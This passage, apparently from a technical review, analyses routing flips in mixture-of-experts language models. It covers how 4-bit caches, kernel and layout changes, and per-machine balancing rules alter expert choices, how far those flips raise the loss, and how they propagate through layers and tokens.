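The route effect accounts for 0.0175 of the 0.0757 nats, or 23%. When Gu repeated the experiment in five fresh processes, the share averaged 31% and ranged from 29% to 34%. Gu attributes the gap to variation between runs and says the first published estimate, also 31%, was high by luck. But 23% is four standard deviations below the average of the five repeats, so variation between processes can't easily explain the gap.

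The total damage probably varied more than the route effect did. The route effect averaged 0.016 nats in the five repeats, close to the earlier 0.0175. Since that was 31% of the total, the total must have been about 0.051 nats, a third less than the earlier 0.0757. The route effect is therefore more stable in nats than as a percentage of the total.

The choice of text adds more uncertainty than the choice of process. Resampling the 96 sequences gave a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 41% for the original estimate. The share was 43% on text that Gu had set aside for a final test.

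### Why the route effect has two values

Changed routes cost 0.0175 nats with the 4-bit cache but only 0.0092 with the clean one. The difference of 0.0083 nats is an interaction, meaning damage that appears only when both the cache and the routes change. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0039 to 0.0124, so it is unlikely to be chance. The total damage has three parts:

0.0582 (cache alone) + 0.0092 (routes alone) + 0.0083 (both together) = 0.0757

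The 23% figure counts the whole interaction as a route effect, and excluding the interaction gives 12%. Both figures are valid. Restoring the routes in the disturbed model would recover 23% of the damage, while giving an intact model the disturbed routes would reproduce 12% of it.

One possible cause of the interaction is that damage grows faster than the error. For example, two errors might push an output score in the same direction by 2 units and 1 unit. If damage is the square of the error, they do damage of 4 and 1 separately but 9 together, and the extra 4 is the interaction. Gu measured the interaction but did not test this or any other cause.

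### What the margin predicts

Gu also tested whether the router margin predicts flips at the scoring layer, where the loss is read. The AUC was 0.772, which is the probability that a random flipped decision had a smaller margin than a random unflipped one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean no relation, so a small margin is a useful but imperfect sign of a flip.

The margin should predict flips better when the disturbance is smaller. With exponential margins and Gaussian noise, as in the earlier example, the AUC is about 0.75 if the typical change in the gap is as large as the average margin, and about 0.95 if it is a tenth as large. A change of kernel should be closer to the second case, although errors that vary in size from token to token would lower the AUC.

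Once a flip has occurred, the margin doesn't predict whether it did harm. Gu called a token harmed if, with the 4-bit cache in both cases, its loss was higher with the changed routes than with the clean ones. By this definition, 57% of flips at the scoring layer were harmful. The margin's AUC for telling harmful flips from helpful ones was 0.490, no better than guessing.

More elaborate predictors did no better. Gu tried a small neural network, decision trees and the token's recent routing history. One test used 80 features, including the margins at all 16 layers. The AUCs ranged from 0.504 to 0.522, and every confidence interval included 0.5. These predictors used only router statistics, so one that uses the full hidden state might still succeed.

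The router chooses before the next token is known, so when the margin is small, either expert may suit that token better. Yoon and colleagues found that the router's choices matched the usefulness of the routes on tokens the model was confident about, but were little guide to it on other tokens.

Gu also restored the clean routes for only some tokens, choosing those tokens in three different ways. The next table gives the share of the route-related damage that each way recovered.

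| Tokens with restored routes | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be harmed | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Random | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Chosen by margin | 3.6% | 4.3% |

Choosing which tokens' routes to restore by margin recovered less than choosing at random. Even choosing tokens known to have been harmed gave no clear advantage in OLMoE and only a small one in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Part of the reason is that the harm labels come from a run that restored every token's routes at once. When only some tokens' routes are restored, the routes that remain changed still affect the chosen tokens through attention, so a token's label may no longer hold.

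### Helpful flips cancel harmful ones

For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Gu reports a harmful component of 0.2036 nats and a helpful one of 0.1819 nats, with 90% cancellation between them. The evidence for OLMoE comes from a different experiment, which smoothed the cut-off so that experts entered and left the set gradually. Smoothing lowered the loss by 0.043 nats on tokens with a harmful flip and raised it by 0.047 nats on tokens with a helpful one. Averaged together, these effects lowered the loss by only about 0.002 nats.

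The flip rate therefore doesn't measure how much the flips raise the loss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens have a flip, and that each flip changes its token's loss by 0.2 nats. If 57 flips raise the loss and 43 lower it, the average loss over all 1,000 tokens rises by 0.0028 nats. If all 100 raise it, the average rises by 0.02 nats, about seven times as much at the same flip rate.

Expert flips can decrease while damage increases. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, keeping the routers in 16-bit precision while compressing the rest of OLMoE to 4 bits made the expert sets change less but raised the increase in loss from 0.0872 to 0.0979 nats. In another test, compressing all 16 layers instead of the first four raised the average distance between expert sets by 40% but the damage by only 9%.

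A correlation between flips and damage is weak evidence that flips cause the damage, because a larger disturbance increases both. *MoEZip* (2026), a paper on shrinking the attention cache by discarding entries, found that flip rates on answer tokens rose as quality fell, and concluded that poor routing was probably the main cause. The same compression did far less harm to a dense model, which supports that conclusion, but the two models differ in more than their routing. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* found a correlation of 0.91 between changed routes and damage across 16 compression settings of OLMoE. But in the earlier replay experiment, the 4-bit copy's routes alone reproduced only 2.7% of its damage.

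The two runs differ even when the effects of flips on the loss cancel out. A flip that lowers the loss still sends the token to a different expert, so anyone who wants to know which experts a model used has to count it as an error.

### Flips at the scoring layer and upstream

To locate the damage, Gu sorted every token into one of three groups and added up the route effects in each:

| Expert sets that changed | Share of the net route effect |
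|---|---|
| Scoring layer, with or without earlier layers | 45% |
| Earlier layers only | 55% |
| None | 0.2% |

These percentages are shares of signed sums, in which helpful flips count as negative. Suppose one group has harmful effects of 20 and helpful effects of 15.5, and another has harmful effects of 10 and helpful effects of 4.5. The net effects are 4.5 and 5.5, so the shares are 45% and 55%, even though the first group's harmful and helpful effects add up to more than twice the second's when sign is ignored. A small change in one of the large sums could shift the shares considerably.

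The sorting can also attribute harm from other layers to the scoring layer. A token with flips at layers 3, 9 and 16 goes into the first group, even if the flip at layer 3 did all the harm. The 45% therefore does not isolate the effect of flips at the scoring layer. Still, tokens whose scoring layer kept the same experts contributed a clear net harm of 0.009 nats, and 55% of these tokens had a higher loss with the changed routes. Recording the routes at only one layer would miss these effects.

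The 0.2% for tokens without any flip may be small because few tokens went through all 16 layers without one, given a disturbance this large. It is therefore not enough to conclude that changes in gating weights hardly matter when the experts stay the same.

### Three ways to fix a route

Studies that hold the routing fixed differ in what they fix. Ma and colleagues fix only the expert set, Gu fixes the set and its gating weights, and Felicio fixes every router logit.

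In the toy layer, for example, A, B and C score 2.0000, 1.2500 and 1.2422 in the reference stack. Suppose they score 1.9000, 1.2400 and 1.2500 in the test stack. The test stack would then select C instead of B.

| What the test stack receives | Experts | Gating weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and C | 0.657, 0.343 |
| Expert set | A and B | 0.659, 0.341 |
| Expert set and weights | A and B | 0.679, 0.321 |
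| All logits | A and B | 0.679, 0.321 |

Replaying only the set of selected experts removes the flips but leaves a small error in the gating weights, so it is the best method for measuring the effect of flips alone. The other two methods also remove that error, so they measure the router's full effect.

Fixing the weights and fixing the logits should give the same layer output, as long as the program breaks ties and computes weights the same way as the reference. For each token and layer of OLMoE, the eight expert numbers take 6 bytes, or 22 with their bf16 weights, while all 64 logits take 128. A researcher can compute the margin afterwards only if the logits were stored.

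*EAC-MoE* ran the same four-way comparison a year before Gu, on two models with weights compressed to 3 bits, and fixed the routes by imposing recorded selection scores. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss. For Mixtral-8x7B, perplexity was 3.84 in the original model, 4.17 with only the routes changed, 4.21 with only the weights compressed, and 4.65 with both. The corresponding increases in loss are 0.082, 0.092 and 0.191 nats. Changing only the routes produced 43% of the combined increase, and restoring the original routes in the compressed model removed 52% of it.

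The next table gives these shares for the experiments that measured the loss.

| Experiment | What it fixed | Damage from changed routes in the intact model | Damage removed by clean routes in the disturbed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*: OLMoE, 4-bit weights | Expert set | 2.7% | not measured |
| Gu: OLMoE, 4-bit cache | Set and weights | 12% | 23% |
| *EAC-MoE*: DeepSeek-MoE-16B, 3-bit weights | Selection scores | 39% | 53% |
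| *EAC-MoE*: Mixtral-8x7B, 3-bit weights | Selection scores | 43% | 52% |

In all three rows with both measurements, the route effect is larger in the disturbed model, so the interaction doesn't seem to be specific to OLMoE or to a rounded cache. The shares rise as the method fixes more of the router's output, but the model and the disturbance also change. Applying all three methods to one model with one disturbance would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

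### Other models and a real 4-bit kernel

Gu repeated parts of the study on other models. In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, changed routes accounted for 29% of the damage, close to the result for OLMoE. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Gu used 384 sequences and adjusted the disturbance to do comparable damage. The best combination of router statistics again failed to separate harmful flips from helpful ones, with an AUC of 0.507.

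A test with a real 4-bit cache was inconclusive. The main experiment only simulated the format by rounding the numbers and then computing with them as usual. When Gu replaced the simulation with a program that packs the cache into 4-bit integers, changed routes accounted for 19% of the increase in loss, with a confidence interval of −11% to 39%. This program uses a better rounding method and raised the loss by only 0.0082 nats, about a ninth as much as the simulation did. The part attributed to changed routes is therefore 0.0016 nats, which is too small to measure reliably with 96 sequences.

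The share due to routing also moves in opposite directions in the two versions as the disturbance grows. In the simulation, it rose from 31% to 58% when the disturbance was about five times as strong. In the real program, it fell from 19% at 4 bits to 13% at 3 bits and 9% at 2 bits.

Gu, the study's only author, describes it as a pilot. Nearly all of its results are for loss. In a test on 500 multiple-choice science questions, the changed routes had no measurable effect on accuracy.

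The disturbance is also much larger than that from a change of kernel. On text that a model wrote itself, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence, so a rise of 0.0757 nats is roughly 50 times the divergence that Ma and colleagues measured between SGLang and Megatron. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ. The simulated and real caches show opposite trends, so neither can be extrapolated to a disturbance as small as a change of kernel.

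## Training runs that differ only in the order of addition

Xin studied a far smaller disturbance, a change in the order of addition during training. The runs had the same initial weights, data and settings, and differed only in how the work was divided among several processes. After 16 training steps, at most about 1 in 1,000 routing decisions differed from the reference run, and roughly 90% of these flips were among the 10% of decisions with the smallest margins. These results are only indirect evidence about inference, because the runs' weights were no longer identical by then.

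### Nine layouts and a nudge to one weight

The base model has about 25 million parameters and picks 4 of 16 experts at each of six layers. It trained on 20 million tokens of web text in 1,221 steps, with 32 sequences per step. At each step, the program sums the gradient, which determines the next change to the weights, over all 32 sequences. If four processes share the work, each sums the gradient for eight sequences, and the program combines the four totals. The processes can also divide the experts among themselves and exchange tokens. Xin calls each way of dividing the work a layout and trained the base model under nine layouts in fp32 on CPUs. The study has 80 runs, including some with other expert counts and some with models of up to 117 million parameters.

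Before training, Xin ran three updates twice under the same layout and got bit-for-bit identical weights, so the differences between layouts don't come from random variation between repeats.

Three control runs kept the reference layout and changed one initial weight by 1 ULP, the smallest possible change. This control comes from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021), which applied it to dense networks. In that paper's image classifier, changing one weight by one bit produced nearly as much variation between trained models as all other sources of randomness combined. If a new layout has no more effect than a 1 ULP change, its effect needs no separate explanation. Xin's fp16 runs lack this control because rounding the weight to fp16 often erased the change.

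At each saved step, Xin ran the models on the same 16,384 held-out tokens. Xin divided each router margin by the spread of that token's scores and counted any result below 0.01 as a near-tie. If the spread is the standard deviation, the toy layer's margin of 0.0085 is just below this threshold.

### Flips by margin

The next table compares five runs with the reference run at step 16. The reference run used one process.

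| Change from the reference run | All decisions | Lowest-margin tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 processes | 0.08% | 0.66% | 0.010% |
| 4 processes | 0.08% | 0.73% | 0.006% |
| 8 processes, experts divided among 4 | 0.06% | 0.60% | 0.005% |
| One weight moved by 1 ULP | 0.06% | 0.56% | 0.008% |
| Different number of CPU threads | 0.10% | 0.86% | 0.012% |

Decisions in the lowest-margin tenth flipped 65 to 130 times as often as the rest. The median margin of a flipped decision was 0.0001 to 0.0002, compared with 0.073 for an unchanged one. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 at step 16 and rounded to 1.000 at step 8 in all five comparisons. Xin doesn't give the number of flips at step 8, which may have been very small.

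Even at step 16, the percentages are based on few flips. Six layers and 16,384 tokens give 98,304 decisions, so rates of 0.06% to 0.10% correspond to about 60 to 100 flips per run. Most are in the lowest-margin tenth of decisions, and about 4 to 11 are in the other nine tenths. If flips were independent, a count of 4 would be consistent with a true average from 1 to 10. In the layout with eight processes, the measured flip rate in the lowest-margin tenth is 120 times the rate in the other nine tenths, but the true ratio could be 50 or 500.

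The differences between the five ratios are therefore mostly noise. Together, the runs have about 336 flips in the lowest-margin tenth and 36 elsewhere, for a ratio of about 80. Even these totals are less certain than they look, because all five comparisons use the same reference run and the same tokens, so a nearly tied decision can flip in several of them.

A bin a tenth wide is also very wide for such small disturbances, and over 99% of the decisions in it didn't flip. In the run with two processes, half of the flips, or about 37, had margins below about 0.0002. In a similar run, Xin found that 6.6% of decisions had margins below 0.01. If those margins are spread evenly, about 130 decisions have margins below 0.0002, and more than a quarter of them flipped.

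The few flips at wide margins need another explanation, because a disturbance of this size should be too small to cause them. The token may have already gone to a different expert in an earlier layer, a possibility covered in a later section.

### The weights already differ

The two models in each comparison have been through 16 separate updates, and each update adds a little to the difference between their weights. The flips come from these weight differences, together with any rounding differences in the evaluation itself, so the 0.08% rate doesn't predict how often two programs disagree when they load the same weights. The routers had also barely been trained, since the model had processed only 262,000 tokens and was still in the 100-step learning-rate warmup.

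Later comparisons are even less informative about inference. From step 128, most decisions differed and the AUC was only about 0.6, because the weights had moved far enough apart to change decisions with wide margins. By the end of training, 92% of expert sets differed between layouts. The KL divergence between the models' predictions was 0.280 nats, 80% of the 0.350 nats between runs with different random seeds. The 1-ULP runs ended at 0.283 nats and the run with a different number of CPU threads at 0.277, so the divergence did not depend on a particular summation order. The models were about equally good, with losses of 4.576 to 4.610 for the nine layouts and 4.582 to 4.626 for new seeds.

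The final difference depends mainly on how much training follows the disturbance. Xin resumed the reference run under new layouts at two points:

| Point of the switch | Expert sets changed at the end | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 92% | 0.280 |
| Step 128 | 58–61% | 0.12–0.13 |
| Step 1,024 | 15% | 0.007 |

A 1-ULP nudge at step 128 or step 1,024 had the same effect as a new layout. This pattern agrees with the results of Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025). In *The Butterfly Effect*, they copied partly trained dense networks, disturbed one copy and trained both with identical data and randomness. Disturbing even a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the effect weakened quickly as the disturbance came later.

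Even the 15% includes the effect of almost 200 further updates, so it reflects training as well as rounding. Measuring inference alone would require running one saved model under two layouts.

### Runs with different rules

Some MoE training rules give different results under different layouts even in exact arithmetic. One is the load-balancing loss, a penalty that encourages the router to use all the experts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the formula

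loss = N × sum of fᵢPᵢ over all experts

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Many training programs compute this loss separately on each machine and average the results.

Suppose one machine has only program code and sends every token to expert A, while another has only prose and sends every token to expert B. The router gives the chosen expert a probability of 0.9 each time. The load-balancing loss is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8 on each machine, so the average is 1.8. Over the whole batch, each expert gets half the tokens and has an average probability of 0.5, so the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1.0, the value for perfectly even use. The two values would differ even in exact arithmetic, and only the per-machine loss pushes each machine to spread its tokens across both experts.

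Expert capacity, a limit on the number of tokens each expert accepts, has the same problem. *Turn Waste into Worth* (2024) defines it as a capacity factor times the number of tokens, divided by the number of experts. With a factor of 1.25, 16 tokens and two experts, each expert accepts 10 tokens from the whole batch, or 5 from each machine if the batch is split evenly between two. If the router assigns expert A 7 tokens on one machine and 3 on the other, the whole-batch limit admits all 10, but the per-machine limit drops 2, so A doesn't process them.

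Xin switched each rule from a whole-batch version to a per-machine version. At step 16, the effect on routing was much larger than that of a new layout alone:

| Change | Decisions flipped | Median margin of flips | Flip rate, lowest-margin tenth | Flip rate, other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 processes, same rules | 0.08% | 0.0002 | 0.66% | 0.010% |
| Per-machine capacity | 3.36% | 0.0046 | 26.70% | 0.764% |
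| Per-machine balancing loss | 2.52% | 0.0037 | 21.35% | 0.427% |

Flips caused by changed rules had margins about twenty times as wide as those caused by rounding alone. Changing capacity produced about 3,300 flips and changing the balancing loss about 2,500, enough to measure well. Among the nine tenths of decisions with the widest margins, these changes produced about 680 and 380 flips, respectively, compared with 4 to 11 for the rounding-only changes.

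Xin turned off token dropping for the evaluation, and the balancing loss affects only the updates, so the rules can change the measured expert choices only through the weights. The flips therefore can't come directly from the rule itself choosing different experts, including at wide margins, as Xin suggests. The contrast is between a small and a large disturbance.

The numbers fit this reading. At step 8, the KL divergence was about 400 times as large with a changed rule as with a new layout. KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, so the disturbance was about 20 times as large, in line with the difference in margins. The formula for a single pair of competing experts also gives roughly the right margins. With the density estimated from near-ties and changes in the gap assumed to be Gaussian, the flip rates imply median flipped margins of 0.00015 for two processes, 0.0063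 for capacity and 0.0047 for the balancing loss. Rastegar gives a mathematical reason for this kind of scaling. Under mild conditions, the share of inputs within a small distance of a routing boundary is at most proportional to that distance.

Sorting flips by margin can help separate rounding from a change of algorithm, and so help find bugs in a rewritten program. A rounding-only change starts in the last digit, so its first flips occur at tiny margins, while a changed rule can produce a disturbance of any size. A flip at a near-tie is consistent with either cause, but many flips at wide margins require a large disturbance.

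The contrast disappears as small differences grow. By step 64, Xin could no longer distinguish the runs with changed rules from those with new layouts, and the final KL divergence was about 0.28 nats for both. A rule change with a very small effect could also look like rounding from the start. The choice of rule can still matter. In a 15-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues lowered the average perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 by balancing over 512 sequences instead of 16.

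### More experts, more near-ties

Xin also varied the number of experts from 8 to 64. The router always picked a quarter of them, and the experts became smaller as their number grew, so the total and active parameter counts stayed the same. These runs used fp16 on a GPU, with one changed layout per setting.

| Experts (chosen) | Near-ties | Flips at step 16 | Expert sets changed at the end | Final output difference (new seed = 1) |
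|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2) | 2.7% | 0.44% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 16 (4) | 6.6% | 0.23% | 94% | 0.81 |
| 32 (8) | 11.9% | 0.25% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 64 (16) | 23.3% | 0.32% | 100% | 0.81 |

Near-ties become more common because more scores fall in the same range. Independent Gaussian scores would have near-ties in roughly 3%, 5%, 10% and 18% of decisions, which is close to what Xin found. The rate also depends on how many experts the router picks. By the same calculation, a router that picks 8 of 128 would have near-ties in about 15% of decisions, fewer than one that picks 16 of 64, because its cut-off is higher in the ranking, where scores are sparser. Model size had little effect. With 16 experts, near-ties rose only from 6.6% to 7.8% as the model grew from 25 to 117 million parameters.

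The margins also support the exponential distribution assumed in the earlier examples. With the median margins that Xin reports at step 16, an exponential distribution predicts near-ties in 2.9%, 9.1%, 13.2% and 23.4% of decisions. Only the prediction for 16 experts is far from the measured rate.

Flips at step 16 didn't increase with near-ties. The model with 8 experts had the most flips, and its two runs had probably diverged further by then. The formula implies that the typical change in the gap was about 12 times as large with 8 experts as with 64, and the median flipped margin was 0.0034 compared with 0.0002. A count of near-ties therefore can't rank models by flip rate unless the disturbance is the same for each model. With 8 experts, the AUC was 0.897, below the range of 0.97 to 1.00 in Xin's abstract.

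Much of the rise from 68% to 100%, measured at the end of training, may occur because a set of 16 experts has more chances to change than a set of two. Suppose every slot had the same independent chance of getting a different expert, whatever the size of the set. A 43% chance would match the 68% for sets of two, and sets of four, eight and 16 would then change in 90%, 99% and almost 100% of decisions. Xin doesn't report the share of slots replaced, which would show whether individual assignments became less reproducible as the sets grew.

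The final difference in outputs stayed near 0.8 of the difference between seeds. Xin suggests that small experts are largely interchangeable, so a token sent to a different one gets a similar result. But every disturbance at the start of training led to about the same final difference, whether it was a new layout, a changed rule or a nudge to one weight. The 0.8 figure may simply be how far two such runs drift apart in 1,221 steps, and it is weak evidence about the effect of any one flip.

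### A dense model trained in the same way

To see whether the router makes training more sensitive, Xin trained a dense model with one feed-forward network as large as the four active experts combined. The next table gives the final KL divergence after a layout change as a fraction of the divergence between seeds.

| Number format | MoE model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| fp16 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

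The coarser format made a large difference to the dense model but almost none to the MoE model. Even in fp16, the MoE model's KL divergence had passed 0.01 nats by step 64, compared with step 128 for the dense model. Xin concludes that one flipped near-tie is enough to make an MoE run diverge, so the size of the rounding error hardly matters.

The dense model may be stable in fp32 partly because its training was short. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in training had much less effect than a new seed when training was short. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test predictions, almost the same as the 5.19% for a new seed. Summers and Dinneen trained their image classifier for 500 passes, while Xin's models processed just 20 million tokens,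 so the value of 0.12 could rise with longer training.

The comparison with the dense model is the main evidence that flips cause the divergence. Flips would concentrate at near-ties even if they were only a result of changing weights. Replaying the routing throughout training would test directly whether flips are the cause, but Xin didn't try this.

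## How flips spread through layers and tokens

Earlier flips may explain the few wide-margin flips in Xin's training runs. Once a token goes to a different expert, its hidden state reaches the next router with a much larger error than rounding alone would cause. How far flips spread depends on how much each one changes the hidden state, whether later layers enlarge or shrink that change, and how narrow the margins are.

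### Local and inherited flips

A flip is local if it occurs even though both routers receive the same input vector, in which case it comes from the router's arithmetic or tie-breaking rule. A flip is inherited if it occurs because the routers' inputs already differed, either from rounding in earlier operations or from an earlier flip.

Layer-input replay separates the two:

1. Run the reference stack on a fixed text. For every token and layer, save the vector that enters the router and the chosen expert set.
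2. Run the test stack on the same text, but overwrite each router's input with the saved vector. Any expert set that still differs is a local flip.
3. Run the test stack again without overwriting anything, and count the flips.

The two counts are best compared decision by decision, because an inherited error can also undo a local flip. Suppose that out of 100,000 decisions, 300 flip in both runs, 9,700 flip only in the free run and 100 flip only with the saved inputs. The local flip rate is 0.4% and the free-running rate is 10%. Inherited errors alone explain the flips in 9.7% of decisions, but subtracting the local rate from the free-running rate gives 9.6%, because the local rate includes the 100 flips that inherited errors undid.

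A researcher can also overwrite the input of the whole layer. The count then includes flips caused by rounding in that layer's attention and normalisation, which come before the router. Fireworks AI did this when it fed hidden states from Transformers into its own layers one at a time, but it compared the layers' outputs instead of their expert sets.

*miniTE* (2026), a paper on training models in a 4-bit format, compared two programs in a similar way. In one test, both programs used the same experts at the layer under study, but the layer's input still contained errors from earlier layers. The relative difference in the experts' first matrix multiplication ranged from 0.04 to 0.61, depending on the layer. Differences also remained when both programs received the same layer input. In a format this coarse, the experts' own arithmetic adds a lot of error even when both programs use the same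 experts.

To measure how many flips come from earlier flips, the researcher can do another run in which the test stack uses the reference's expert sets throughout, while recording the set each router would have chosen. Where a recorded set differs from the reference's, ordinary errors alone caused the difference. Any additional flips in the free run are due to earlier flips.

Compressing a model but not its routers produces mainly inherited flips. *EAC-MoE* kept the routers at their original precision and adjusted each one to compensate for errors in the compressed layers before it. At an average of 2.06 bits per weight, compression raised the perplexity of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from 7.22 to 9.92, and adjusting the routers lowered it to 8.30. The adjustment removed 60% of the increase for this model and 25% for Mixtral-8x7B.

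### How large the jump is

When two near-tied experts B and C swap places, as in the toy layer, the layer's output moves by

J = g × (E_C(x) − E_B(x))

Here g is the gating weight at the cut-off. If the two scores aren't close, the other gating weights change too. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit for this case. It treats the gating weights as amounts to move from the old experts to the new ones. Each amount is multiplied by the distance between the two experts' outputs, and the results are added up. The output can't move further than the smallest total among all the ways of moving the weights.

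In an earlier example, the weights changed from 0.679 on A and 0.321 on B to 0.657 on A and 0.343 on C. This moves 0.321 from B to C and 0.022 from A to C, so the output changes by at most

0.321 × (distance between B and C) + 0.022 × (distance between A and C)

Swapping one expert can change a large part of the layer's output. Suppose a layer picks eight experts with equal gating weights, and all expert outputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The combined output has length 0.35, and replacing one expert moves it by 0.18, half of that length.

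A small disturbance is unlikely to involve a third expert. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the share of inputs within a small distance of a two-way tie is roughly proportional to that distance, while the share near a three-way tie is proportional to its square. They also prove that a randomly drifting hidden state first reaches a tie between only two experts. These results support using the formula for a single pair of competing experts when the noise is small.

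The lower limit on the chance of reaching a tie includes paths that cross the boundary and come back. A comparison of two programs detects only differences at the end, so this limit isn't a flip rate. For a single pair, it is twice the chance of ending on the other side.

### From one router to the next

An MoE layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the jump stays there and later layers read it. At the next router, the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th experts changes by

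D = (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) · Δx

Here wₖ and wₖ₊₁ are the two experts' rows in the router matrix, and Δx is the difference in the normalised hidden state.

Suppose the hidden state has length 10, so the jump of 0.18 changes it by 1.8%. If the router's scores typically vary by 1 nat, a 1.8% change in an unrelated direction moves each score by about 0.018 nats. If the margins are exponentially distributed with a median of 0.06 nats, the next decision has about a 10% chance of flipping. If instead the only difference is that one program rounds the hidden state to bf16 at this point, the hidden state changes by about 0.15% and the chance of a flip is about 1%.

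The lengths in this example are made up to illustrate how one flip can lead to others. If the jump stays the same size relative to the hidden state, it has the same 10% chance of causing a flip at every later router, so it causes one more flip on average over ten layers. If later layers double the length of the hidden state, normalisation halves the jump's relative size, and the chance falls to about 5%.

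Attention also carries the jump to later tokens, but only in deeper layers, because each layer runs attention before the experts. In a model with 48 MoE layers processing a 1,000-token text, a flip on the first token in the first layer can affect 47,000 other routing decisions. A flip in the last layer affects only the output for that token.

A later token that gives 1% of its attention to the flipped token receives roughly 1% of the jump, but many tokens may receive a disturbance of this size. When disturbances are small, the chance of a flip is proportional to their size, so 100 tokens that each receive 1% of the jump should have about as many new flips in total as one token that receives all of it.

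In each attention head, a token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average token receives a total weight of 1. If attention passes on, at full size, the difference that a flip causes, that difference could cause about as many new flips through attention as through the original token's hidden state. Some tokens will therefore have inherited flips even though their routes matched in every earlier layer.

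### When errors grow and when they die out

Wang, Gong and colleagues describe the error from one step to the next with

e_next ≤ L × e + a + r

Here e is the difference between the two programs' hidden states before the layer. L is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply that difference if both programs use the same experts, a is the rounding error added in the layer, and r is the extra error from using different experts.

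The last term depends on e, because a larger error causes more flips. Let s be the average change in the gap at the cut-off per unit of error. The chance of a flip is then about ρ(0) × s × e / 2, where ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero. Multiplying it by the jump's length, written |J|, gives

e_next ≈ (L + ρ(0) × s × |J| / 2) × e + a

The error levels off if the factor in brackets is below 1, grows by the same amount in each layer if it is 1, and grows by an increasing amount if it is above 1. The flip term is about 0.12, measured relative to the length of the hidden state as in the example above. The next table shows the average error after 48 layers when the initial error is zero.

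| L | Factor with flips | Final error without flips | Final error with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 5a | 12a |
| 0.90 | 1.02 | 10a | 79a |
| 1.00 | 1.12 | 48a | 1,900a |

In the middle row, the error would level off if the experts stayed the same, but flips make it grow. The last value is too high in practice, because the chance of a flip stops rising in proportion to the error once the error is as large as a typical margin.

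L can be below 1 even if the layer doesn't shrink the difference itself. If a layer makes the hidden state 5% longer and leaves the difference unchanged, the relative difference falls by about 5%. Rounding can also remove a difference when both programs' values round to the same number.

Wang, Gong and colleagues prove a similar formula as an upper limit. Its flip term is larger because it uses the largest possible jump and counts every decision with a margin below twice the largest score error as a flip. They also assume that margins are no smaller on tokens with large errors than on other tokens. A histogram of margins can't confirm this because it doesn't show which tokens have large errors.

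If the largest error in a token's scores averages 0.001 nats and the margins are exponentially distributed with a median of 0.06 nats, the flip rate is at most 2.3% under the assumption. Without it, the limit rises to about 21%, because the errors could fall mainly on the decisions with the smallest margins.

*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies a related problem in networks with coarse number formats. If a network rounds its whole hidden state after every step, the error bound includes a term proportional to the number of steps, as in the L = 1 case without flips. When routes depend on the hidden state, Soltanalian requires a small-gain condition. Such a condition generally means that a disturbance must shrink each time it goes around a feedback loop, which here runs from the hidden state to the choice of experts and back.

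### A condition that rules out a cascade

If every margin is wide enough, no flip occurs and a cascade can't start. Theorem 28 in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* states the condition for every step as

margin > 2 × (β + L_R × ē)

Here β is the largest difference between the two routers' scores when they receive the same input. The term L_R × ē is the most by which inherited errors can move the scores. It multiplies the largest score change per unit of error, L_R, by an upper limit on the inherited error, ē. This limit follows

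ē_next = L × ē + η

where η is the largest new error that a layer can add while the experts stay the same, including small changes in their gating weights.

The condition is the earlier 2e rule with the score error split into a local part and an inherited part. The proof goes layer by layer. If the margin is wide enough at the first router, both programs use the same experts, so the error can't exceed ē at the second router. If the margin is also wide enough there, the same argument bounds the error at the third, and so on.

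Thin margins make the condition hard to meet. The next table gives the share of tokens that would meet it at all 48 routers of a model, assuming that margins are exponentially distributed with a median of 0.06 nats and independent across layers.

| Largest score error | Tokens that meet the condition |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats in every layer | 90% |
| 0.001 nats in every layer | 33% |
| 0.0001 nats in the first layer, rising by 0.0001 per layer | 7% |
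| 0.001 nats in the first layer, rising by 0.001 per layer | practically none |

A guarantee for a whole text needs wide enough margins for every token, because attention links the tokens. A 1,000-token text involves 48,000 decisions, and under the same assumptions the smallest margin would average 0.0000018 nats. The scores at that decision would have to agree between implementations to within 0.0000009 nats. For scores between 2 and 4, this is about four steps in fp32 and far less than one step in bf16.

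Wang, Gong and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to expect wide margins at every step. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a token can fail it and still keep the same experts throughout. It is mainly useful for checking single tokens or the first few layers, where the inherited error is still small.

### Measured flip rates by layer

*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compared OLMoE's expert sets on an AMD GPU with those from a reference run on an NVIDIA GPU at the same 131,072 token positions. The next table gives the share of expert sets that changed.

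| Number format on AMD | First layer | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Native bf16 | 0.5% | 15–18% |
| Conversion to fp32 | 7.1% | higher than native bf16 |
| fp16 | 7.4% | higher than native bf16 |

The more precise formats caused more flips in every layer, probably because the reference run also rounds to bf16, as the close match in the first layer suggests. A program that skips this rounding is more accurate but further from the reference.

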